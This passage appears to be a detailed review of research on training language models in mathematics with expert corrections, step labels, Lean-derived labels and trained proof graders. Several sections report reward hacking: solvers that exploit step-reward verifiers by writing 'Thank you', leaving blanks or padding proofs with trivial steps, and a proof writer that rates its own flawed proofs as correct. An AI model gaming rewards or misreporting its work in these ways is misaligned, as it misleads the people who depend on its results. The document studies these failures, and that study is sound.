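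Language models wrote the critiques in all of these experiments, so none of the experiments measured how much an expert's critique would help. Indirect evidence suggests that better critiques help. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the critic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 57.1% to 52.0%. They also read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found mistakes in about 20%, such as missed errors and objections to correct steps. Specialists would presumably make fewer mistakes. But at ten minutes each, 50,000 critiques would take them more than 8,000 hours, and the models improved a good deal even though about a fifth of the critiques contained mistakes.

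### Experiments with repairs and expert solutions

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested repairs more directly in *InT*. They took problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed dozens of times. For each problem, they gave the model its own failed attempt and a reference solution, and asked it to find the first wrong step and rewrite only that step. People had written many of the reference solutions and Gemini supplied missing ones, but the model wrote all the repairs.

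On 334 problems that the model had never solved in 128 attempts, continuing from the wrong step led to a correct answer 0.07% of the time. Continuing from a step repaired with the help of a reference solution raised the rate to 1.56%, but when the model wrote the repair without one, the rate was only 0.17%. Seeing the reference solution therefore made the repairs about nine times as effective. This difference is probably the best available measure of what an informed corrector contributes at the point of failure.

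The researchers then trained the model on 1,076 repairs. For the proof about primes, the training text would be steps 1 to 3 and the new step 4, with nothing after it. In a comparison on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on text that ended at the repair, but 111 after training on complete corrected solutions. The researchers suspect that copying the ending leaves the model less room to explore in the reinforcement learning that follows.

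After that reinforcement learning, the model scored 25.6% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, up from 11.7% at the start. Most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning, which brought the score to 23.5% without any repairs. The test used only 40 problems from the set, so the remaining two points amount to less than one problem. Averaged over all four test benchmarks, repairs raised the score modestly, from 32.0 to 34.9. The paper's overall average shows a wider gap because it includes the training problems.

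Imitating the reference solutions made the model worse. After imitation and the same reinforcement learning, it averaged 21.2 on the four benchmarks, compared with 25.1 for the original model without further training. Yang and colleagues found that the reference solutions were the least probable of all the training texts under the original model, and that less probable texts tended to give worse results. They think training a model on very improbable text makes its output more random and disrupts reasoning that already works, though they note that the correlation doesn't prove this. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also warns that people's solutions can be too concise, or too unlike the model's own reasoning, to teach more than superficial imitation, especially to small models.

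Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found the same harm and a way to avoid it. Their two training sets are 417 past AIME problems with solutions contributors wrote for an online community, and 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on the AIME solutions made it worse on new problems. The researchers blame "didactic shortcuts", places where the writer leaves out steps a human reader can fill in. In the repaired proof about primes, "so their product is a multiple of 8" is a small shortcut of this kind, because the reader has to multiply one number's factor of 4 by the other's factor of 2.

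Their method gives a copy of the model the expert's solution and has it rewrite the solution in full, in its own style. Because this copy is given the conclusion in advance, it may force a calculation to the right result without deriving it. To discourage this, the researchers give a second copy only the intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next. The training objective moves the model towards the first copy and away from the second.

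With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this method raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right by up to 31%. It also let the models trained on Chen's proofs perform about as well as before with half the text. The 128-attempt measure is generous, since someone has to pick out the right attempt. Even so, the experiment shows that a few hundred solutions written by people can improve a model on problems it could not solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same AIME problems made the model worse.

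### What Google DeepMind disclosed about its olympiad system

Google DeepMind's account of its work for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is the fullest disclosure of how a leading developer used expert solutions. An advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the company trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more theorem-proving data. It also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and included general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. The acknowledgements thank 50 named experts "for providing data and evaluations".

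The word "access" could mean that the model trained on the solutions or that it could consult them while it worked. The company also didn't give the size of the corpus or say who wrote it. The corpus may not have mattered much for the medal. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* includes a later statement from Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at the company, that a Deep Think system without the olympiad material or the special instructions could reach the same score. But the test had only six problems, and two systems of different strength could easily solve the same five. The statement also doesn't cover everything the 50 experts supplied, some of which may have gone into training both systems.

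### Whether finished proofs hide too much

Some mathematicians would expect finished solutions to make poor training data. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, argues that collections of theorems and proofs leave out most of what mathematicians do. To find a proof, people guess intermediate results, look for counterexamples and borrow ideas from similar theorems, but textbooks and articles rarely record this. The paper calls for data on these activities and for "motivated proofs" (an idea from George Pólya in 1949), which explain why someone would think of each step.

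The six-step proof treats 3 and 8 separately without giving a reason. A motivated version would start from 24 = 3 × 8 and try some examples. For p = 5 the even neighbours are 4 and 6, for p = 7 they are 6 and 8, and for p = 11, 10 and 12. Each pair contains a multiple of 4, which is the fact step 4 needed. A model that had learnt to try examples might not have made the mistake.

*Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, makes a similar complaint. The blogger has spent weeks proving a theorem and then written up only the last day's work, but doubts that even recording everything mathematicians say and write would be enough, because the important ideas happen in their heads and they can rarely explain where those ideas came from.

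The experiments support the complaint about finished proofs, since two groups made models worse by training them directly on such proofs. They give less support to the proposed remedy. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competitors to solve 50 contest problems and document their thinking in great detail. The group then revised the solutions three times. The second version marked false starts and changes of approach, the third added special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them. The revised solutions are close to what advocates of motivated proofs want.

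The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. It scored between 3.9% and 5.5%, with 4.5% after training on the version in order of discovery. The same model scored 19.3% after training on 50 solutions to the same problems, of similar length, by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. It scored 21.2% after training on 50 of QwQ's solutions with wrong final answers. Deleting phrases such as "but wait" made little difference, so the benefit didn't come from reflective-sounding wording.

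Du and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' differing styles were part of the problem, and having a language model edit the fourth version did raise the score, to 10.0% at best. The experiment is a limited test of the discovery argument because it used only fifty examples, and the volunteers were reconstructing their thinking for an audience rather than recording it. The benchmark also rewards short numerical answers, whereas Frieder and colleagues want models that can help with research. Still, the experiment shows that a human account of discovery isn't automatically good training data, even when experienced problem-solvers write it for that purpose.

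How closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself may better explain the results. Expert solutions helped after a model had rewritten them, and repairs helped when they changed one step of the model's own attempt. If so, a marked-up machine proof is among the most useful forms of correction, and a mathematician's published paper is among the least useful. AI-assisted mathematics routinely produces marked-up proofs. The software can log every failed attempt, including the weeks of work that a human author would leave out, and the expert's repair then appears alongside the model's mistake, as Lackenby's did. None of these experiments trained a model on such records.

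## What labels on individual proof steps achieve

Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of step labels, but they have not yet published large collections of mathematicians' repairs. Experiments since 2022 have tested what models learn from the labels. The labels clearly help to train verifiers, but there is much less evidence that they improve the solver, the model that writes the proofs. Recent work has begun to replace the human labellers with Lean.

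### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a language model with 70 billion weights and grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first step containing a major mistake. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as wrong, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

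The researchers trained two verifiers. One learnt to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, which a program can check. The other started from the first one's weights and learnt from the annotators' step labels. The solver wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers used each verifier's scores to choose which one to submit. The submitted answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the answer-trained verifier and 14.1% with the step-trained one.

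Raters also checked the reasoning in solutions with right answers. They found a faulty step in 4.4% of those chosen with the answer-trained verifier and 3.5% of those chosen with the step-trained one. That difference means little, because the raters often disagreed. Faults that both raters marked appeared in only 0.6% and 0.5% of the solutions, respectively.

The human labels added so little because the answer-trained verifier had already learnt to check steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold for other kinds of problem.

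Rewarding only right answers worked poorly when no verifier was involved. A solver trained this way reached the right answer about as often as one trained to imitate people's solutions, but 19.8% of its right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the imitating solver. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still found the correct number of face masks.

### Choosing among finished solutions

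*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used many more labels and harder problems, from a set of competition questions called MATH. Labellers marked the steps of a GPT-4-based model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but saw no reference solution. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

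The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each had to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. A mathematician who finds the gap in a plausible chatbot proof is labelling the same kind of example, so corrections from AI-assisted mathematics could be unusually informative.

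The verifier scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the individual steps being correct. In the six-step proof that 24 divides p² − 1, step 4 is false. If the verifier assigns that step a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.9, the proof scores 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.06. If step 4 were repaired and also assigned 0.9, the proof would score about 0.53.

For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions and the step-trained verifier picked the one it scored highest, which was right 78.2% of the time. An answer-trained verifier, despite training on about ten times as many solutions as the step-trained one, did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions per question, the step-trained verifier scored 72.9%, the answer-trained one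 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

Those two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller controlled comparison. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used labels from the large step-trained verifier. Training on step labels gave better results than training on answer labels at every dataset size. This is good evidence that it helps to know where a solution goes wrong, although the labels came from a model imitating people. It could also reconcile the two studies, since a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, and step labels do better as their number grows.

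None of this improved the solver, which Lightman and colleagues deliberately left unchanged. The 78.2% measures how well the verifier chose among finished solutions. On one problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the solver succeeded in about 0.1% of its attempts, or roughly two in 1,860. The verifier picked a correct solution, but this did not change the solver's success rate. To produce a better solver, a feedback loop needs a further stage in which the solver trains on the verifier's picks or receives its scores as rewards.

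### Using step labels to train the solver

Uesato and colleagues had already tried that stage. In their version of reinforcement learning, a verifier picked the best of 96 candidates and the solver learnt to imitate it, for up to five rounds. The solver then answered each test problem once, without a verifier. Its error rate fell from 41.1% before this training to 34.4% with the step-trained verifier, 31.2% with the answer-trained verifier and 35.0% with a plain check of the final answer. The human step labels helped the solver, but the answer-trained verifier, which didn't need them, helped more.

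DeepSeek considered step rewards while developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model, but decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, enough good labels are hard to get, since models label unreliably and people are too slow. Third, a solver trained against a verifier learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and retraining the verifier takes more computation and complicates the process. Such verifiers are good at ranking finished answers, according to the paper, but DeepSeek found the advantage too small to justify the extra computation they needed during training.

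Other experiments show how easily a solver can exploit step rewards. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a solver that learnt to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to leave the answer blank. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that included the average score of the steps led the solver to write more and more steps, because extra true steps can raise the average. A proof with one false step in six averages 5/6, or 0.83. Adding six trivial true steps raises the average to 11/12, or 0.92, but the proof is still wrong. *Stop Summation* recommends adding rewards based on known answers, so step labels work best alongside mechanical checks and cannot replace them.

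Formal proofs avoid some of these difficulties, because each command in Lean is a natural step and Lean reports which ones fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models that write formal proofs with one reward for the whole proof and another for each step, treating everything from the first error onwards as wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's score rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, but stayed at about 19% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Some of the gain came from the whole-proof reward, so the step labels contributed less than the full 2.5 percentage points. In most of the tests, though, the two rewards together did better than the whole-proof reward alone.

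### Human labels and automatic ones

If step labels are mainly useful for training verifiers, it matters who can supply them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the standard test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and a verifier has to find the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. The verifier's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that never reports an error scores 0.

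Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics found it hard to mark the errors. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. At least three of up to five annotators had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few agreed. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three annotators all agreed on 66.7% of those to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad set. Research proofs have no reference solution, and experts would probably disagree about them even more.

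The annotations also show that a right final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH problems. Rewarding a model for right answers would reinforce these wrong steps.

The same team then compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model with 7 billion weights separately on human labels from PRM800K, on labels from another language model acting as judge, and on labels from sampled continuations. For the last kind, a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step is labeled correct if any completion reaches the known answer. The table gives each verifier's ProcessBench score and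 the share of problems answered correctly when it chose among eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Choosing among eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with less than a third as many examples. They came only from MATH problems, but their advantage carried over to harder olympiad sets. Sampled continuations would probably miss the false step in the proof about 24, because the proof goes on to reach a true conclusion.

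The ranking reversed when the verifiers chose among solutions, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test scores only the final answer, so a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a correct answer with bad reasoning. ProcessBench is the more relevant measure for mathematicians, who need the proof to be right.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the labeller, because PRM800K contains different solutions from the two automatic sets. The judge was also a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a stronger one might do better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds that a verifier trained on inferred labels does very badly on ProcessBench. But automatic labels can work well if developers filter them strictly. The strongest verifier in that paper's comparison, released by the Qwen team, relies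 on automatic labels. The team kept only solutions for which the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the first error was.

### Labels from Lean

Labeling steps by sampling continuations requires a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to label proofs without people or final answers. The researchers took about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, mostly from two public collections. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof of each, pairing every sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean that carried it out. The model made one attempt at each proof and never saw Lean's response, because the researchers wanted to label genuine mistakes and the model might have repaired them with that feedback.

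Lean then checked the formal lines in order. The sentences before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the sentence at the failure and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". But a line of Lean can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In one proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n, the model used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but cited it in a form that the installed version of Lean's library did not accept. The researchers therefore used a second call to a language model to read each error message, try once to repair a purely formal fault, and otherwise classify the failure. They kept a failed proof only if its first error was classified as mathematical.

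The result was 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels, produced without human annotation. Of these proofs, 4,264 contain an error. Lean is not used after this. The verifier reads only the sentences, so it can check proofs that nobody has translated into Lean.

The verifier labels every step, gives a verdict on the whole proof, and earns the reward

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

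For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

The paper's example is a six-step proof in group theory. Step 5 asserts without justification that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 both count as wrong. A verifier that flags only step 6 accepts all four correct steps and catches one of the two wrong ones, so R_step is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. It also correctly judges the proof to be wrong, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Flagging both wrong steps would earn 1. Flagging all six steps would earn 0.3, because the share of correct steps accepted would be 0, and accepting all six would earn nothing.

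Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on these labels for 500 updates, and trained another copy in the same way on PRM800K. The table compares them on five tests of checking. LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs held back from the new dataset, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. The last column shows a leading commercial model that received the same instructions but none of this training.

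| Test | Before training | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

The copy of the model trained on Lean labels scored higher than the copy trained on human labels on four of the five tests. The exception was ProcessBench, where human labels were clearly better and Lean labels hardly helped. A third copy was trained to solve problems instead. Its share of right answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at checking proofs, so the gains in the table came from training in verification rather than from mathematical training in general.

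The gain was smaller when a verifier had to pick one of 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem. The verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

### Why Lean's labels did better

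The two datasets differ in content as well as in who labelled them. PRM800K consists of short solutions that lead to a final answer, and LeanPRM consists of proofs. Models trained on each dataset did best on tests that resembled it. ProcessBench has short solutions like PRM800K, while LeanPRM-Bench and IMO-GradingBench have proofs. LeanPRM-Bench was made with the same process and the same Claude models as LeanPRM, so the other four tests are better evidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

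Each verifier was trained for 500 updates, which covered the LeanPRM proofs about three times but less than half of PRM800K. This difference probably matters less than the kind of problem, since the verifier trained on PRM800K had improved little in the second half of its training.

Lean also applies a stricter standard than some people do. It rejects a true step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The researchers think this difference explains most of why their verifier did worse on ProcessBench than one trained on human labels, because theirs would flag errors too early, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the human labels led to better results there partly because they matched the test's conventions.

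The accuracy of the labels is a more serious weakness. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels. Before the final filtering, it found an error in only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. It then examined 30 flagged steps from each of several classes of error. It judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound in the classes that concern Lean's formalities, and the researchers removed those classes. It also judged 13 of 30 sound in each of the two largest remaining classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. If that rate held for all 4,264 flawed proofs, about 1,850 would have a sound step marked as the first error. Claude may have missed real gaps, so the true figure could be lower.

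A verifier trained on such noisy labels still checked proofs better than one trained on human labels. A developer who needs a small proof checker therefore has good reason to use Lean's labels on proofs before paying people to label more short solutions. The result is much weaker evidence about a specialist's judgement, because PRM800K's labellers had to pass a screening test on competition problems, which doesn't require the expertise a topologist brings to a proof in topology. The method also needs a theorem statement in Lean, and a new research problem may not have one.

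Without any of this training, the commercial model Claude Fable 5.1 beat both small verifiers on all five tests. Labels that improve a small model may not improve a leading one, and neither dataset has been tried here on a model that strong.

A fairer test would have mathematicians label the same proofs that Lean labelled, and then train two copies of a model, one on each set of labels. At ten minutes a proof, labelling all 10,634 would take about 1,800 hours. The work would fall to about 700 hours if the test kept Lean's labels on the sound proofs, which held up well in the audit, and mathematicians checked only whether the flagged step in each flawed proof is really wrong. This would also direct their time to Lean's least reliable labels.

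## How a trained grader multiplies a few expert grades

An expert can give a proof one overall grade much faster than they can label every step. DeepSeek used such grades to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it released in November 2025. Experts graded a sample of proofs, a verifier learnt to predict the grades, and its predictions then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). This is the best-documented case of experts' judgement being used to train a model in mathematics.

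Developers need a trained grader because training uses far more grades than people can supply. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs over four weeks. The training described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses 2,048 proof attempts for each update of the weights, so the grader scores more proofs in three updates than those judges did in four weeks.

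### Teaching a verifier to grade

DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiad problems and others that ask for proofs. One of the company's reasoning models wrote the proofs. It tended to write short proofs with mistakes, so the researchers had it revise its work over several rounds. Experts then graded a random sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, giving 0.5 to a proof that was generally sound but had minor errors or missing details. Under the grading guidelines, a proof that relied on a published result could not get 1 unless it proved that result too.

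The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis that lists any errors and ends with a grade. In training, its reward was 1 minus the gap between its grade and the expert's, or 0 if the analysis was in the wrong format. An analysis could therefore include invented errors and still earn the full reward, as long as its grade matched the expert's.

Models sometimes reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 888 expert-annotated proofs of university-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts' annotations.

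DeepSeek's remedy was to have experts grade the verifier's analyses as well. An analysis gets 0 if every error it reports is unreasonable. It gets 0.5 if only some are, or if its wording or its grade is wrong, and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

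R_format is 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise, R_score is the original reward for the grade, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis.

Take again the six-step proof that 24 divides p² − 1, in which only step 4 is false, and suppose that an expert gave it 0.5. If the meta-verifier follows its guidelines exactly, the verifier earns these rewards:

| Verifier's analysis | Predicted grade | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
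|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults step 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faults step 4 and, wrongly, step 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faults only step 2, wrongly | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no error | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from an unusual instruction to the meta-verifier, which must treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious ones. The meta-verifier therefore discourages the verifier from inventing errors, but only R_score penalises it for missing them. This makes the meta-verifier's task easier, because checking whether a reported error is real takes less skill than finding one.

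With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier measured the quality and the verifier had just been trained to score well on that measure. Experts' grades for the same analyses would have been a better test, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

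### Rewarding the model that writes proofs

The simplest way to train the proof writer is to use the verifier's grade as its reward. But when the researchers asked the writer to prove a statement and assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues saw something similar in other companies' models. Three of the four they compared were least accurate when judging their own proofs.

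DeepSeek therefore trained the writer to follow each proof with an honest assessment. The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

where R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_Z scores the self-assessment in the same way as a verifier's analysis, by multiplying R_score and R_meta, but R_score now compares the writer's grade for its own proof with the verifier's grade. The table gives the most the writer can earn.

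| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Calculation | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |

A writer can earn 0.24 for a wrong proof if it labels the proof wrong and identifies a genuine flaw. It earns nothing if it labels the proof right.

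The formula encourages only a little caution, though. Let q be the writer's estimate of the probability that the verifier will give its proof a 1 rather than a 0. The expected reward is q for claiming success and at most 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q) for admitting failure. The first is larger whenever q is above 0.5, so the writer does best to call a proof correct whenever the verifier seems more likely than not to accept it, while most mathematicians would want to be much surer. The reward also depends on the verifier's grade rather than on whether the proof is correct, so it can favor wrong proofs that the verifier accepts.

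The self-assessment may not be essential. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA largely copied DeepSeek's reward for its Nemotron model but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, so self-assessment no longer counted. Its system still scored 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one above the gold-medal cutoff. But separate verifiers checked every proof while the system worked, so it depended less on the proof-writing model's ability to judge its own work.

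### Replacing the experts' grades

As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder for the verifier to find. The verifier needed new examples to learn from, and people took longer to grade them because the problems were harder and the errors subtler. At first the researchers helped the human graders by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They noticed that the graders' job had become one of confirming or dismissing reported errors, which the meta-verifier could already do, and so they automated it:

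1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

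Shao and colleagues don't give the values of n, m and k. Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and the verifier analyses the proof about primes. Five analyses report no error, two report the error in step 4, and one wrongly reports an error in step 2. The last three each give a grade of 0.5. If the meta-verifier confirms only the two that report the error in step 4, the proof gets 0.5, even though most of the analyses found no error. If only one analysis had found the error in step 4, the proof would have gone to an expert or been discarded.

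The rule gives a few confirmed objections more weight than many approvals because a single analysis can easily miss an error. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the error, eight independent analyses will all miss it about 6% of the time, and 64 will almost never all miss it. More analyses don't help if the verifier can't recognise the error. The proof then gets a grade of 1, and the next verifier trains on that grade as if it were right.

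In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure. DeepSeek's cycle of better proofs and better verifiers needed experts to start it but then ran for two rounds without new grades from them, which fits poorly with the idea of a loop that runs on mathematicians' corrections.

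### Results in 2025 and since

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs.

The system used a lot of computation to get these results. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in all. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of its analyses. The model therefore graded proofs while solving the competition problems as well as during training, and the scores don't separate the effects of the two. In single attempts at 91 easier problems, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area tested, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring.

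These were leading results in November 2025, but other systems have since passed them. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). By September, OpenAI's agents had proved blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, a far harder problem than any in a school competition.

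We don't know how much of DeepSeek's result came from the experts. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs or analyses the experts graded, and they didn't train a version of the system without those grades. A fair test would train a second proof writer using grades from a general-purpose model instead of the experts' grades, keep everything else the same and compare the two. Without such a test, the improvement could be due mainly to the experts, to the large amount of checking or to the model that DeepSeek started from. The experts may also have helped in a second way. In each round the proof writer started from the verifier's weights, so it could have learnt something from practice at grading before it received any reward for a proof.

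### Graders before and after training on experts' grades

Smaller projects have compared a grader before and after it learnt from experts' grades. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification and could comment on individual sentences. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges make mistakes independently, each with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5%.

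Dekoninck and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train a model with 8 billion weights. On 292 proofs of problems it had not seen, the model agreed with the judges 83.8% of the time, up from 70.7% before training. A majority vote over five attempts raised this to 88.1%, equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to the rate at which the judges agreed with one another. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, not far below the untrained model.

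The improvement did not carry over to a different set of proofs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tested this grader and one of their own built from the same base model. They had three language models make five judgements of each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each group of similar proofs, and the researchers discarded any group in which the models and people disagreed too often. In the remaining groups, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time. The checking took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to grade everything by hand. The table shows the percentage of proofs each grader judged correctly.

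| Grader | Test from the Open Proof Corpus | Test from *ProofVerifier* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Trained on about 3,000 proofs graded by people | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| Trained on about 21,000 proofs graded mainly by models | 75.7 | 76.8 |

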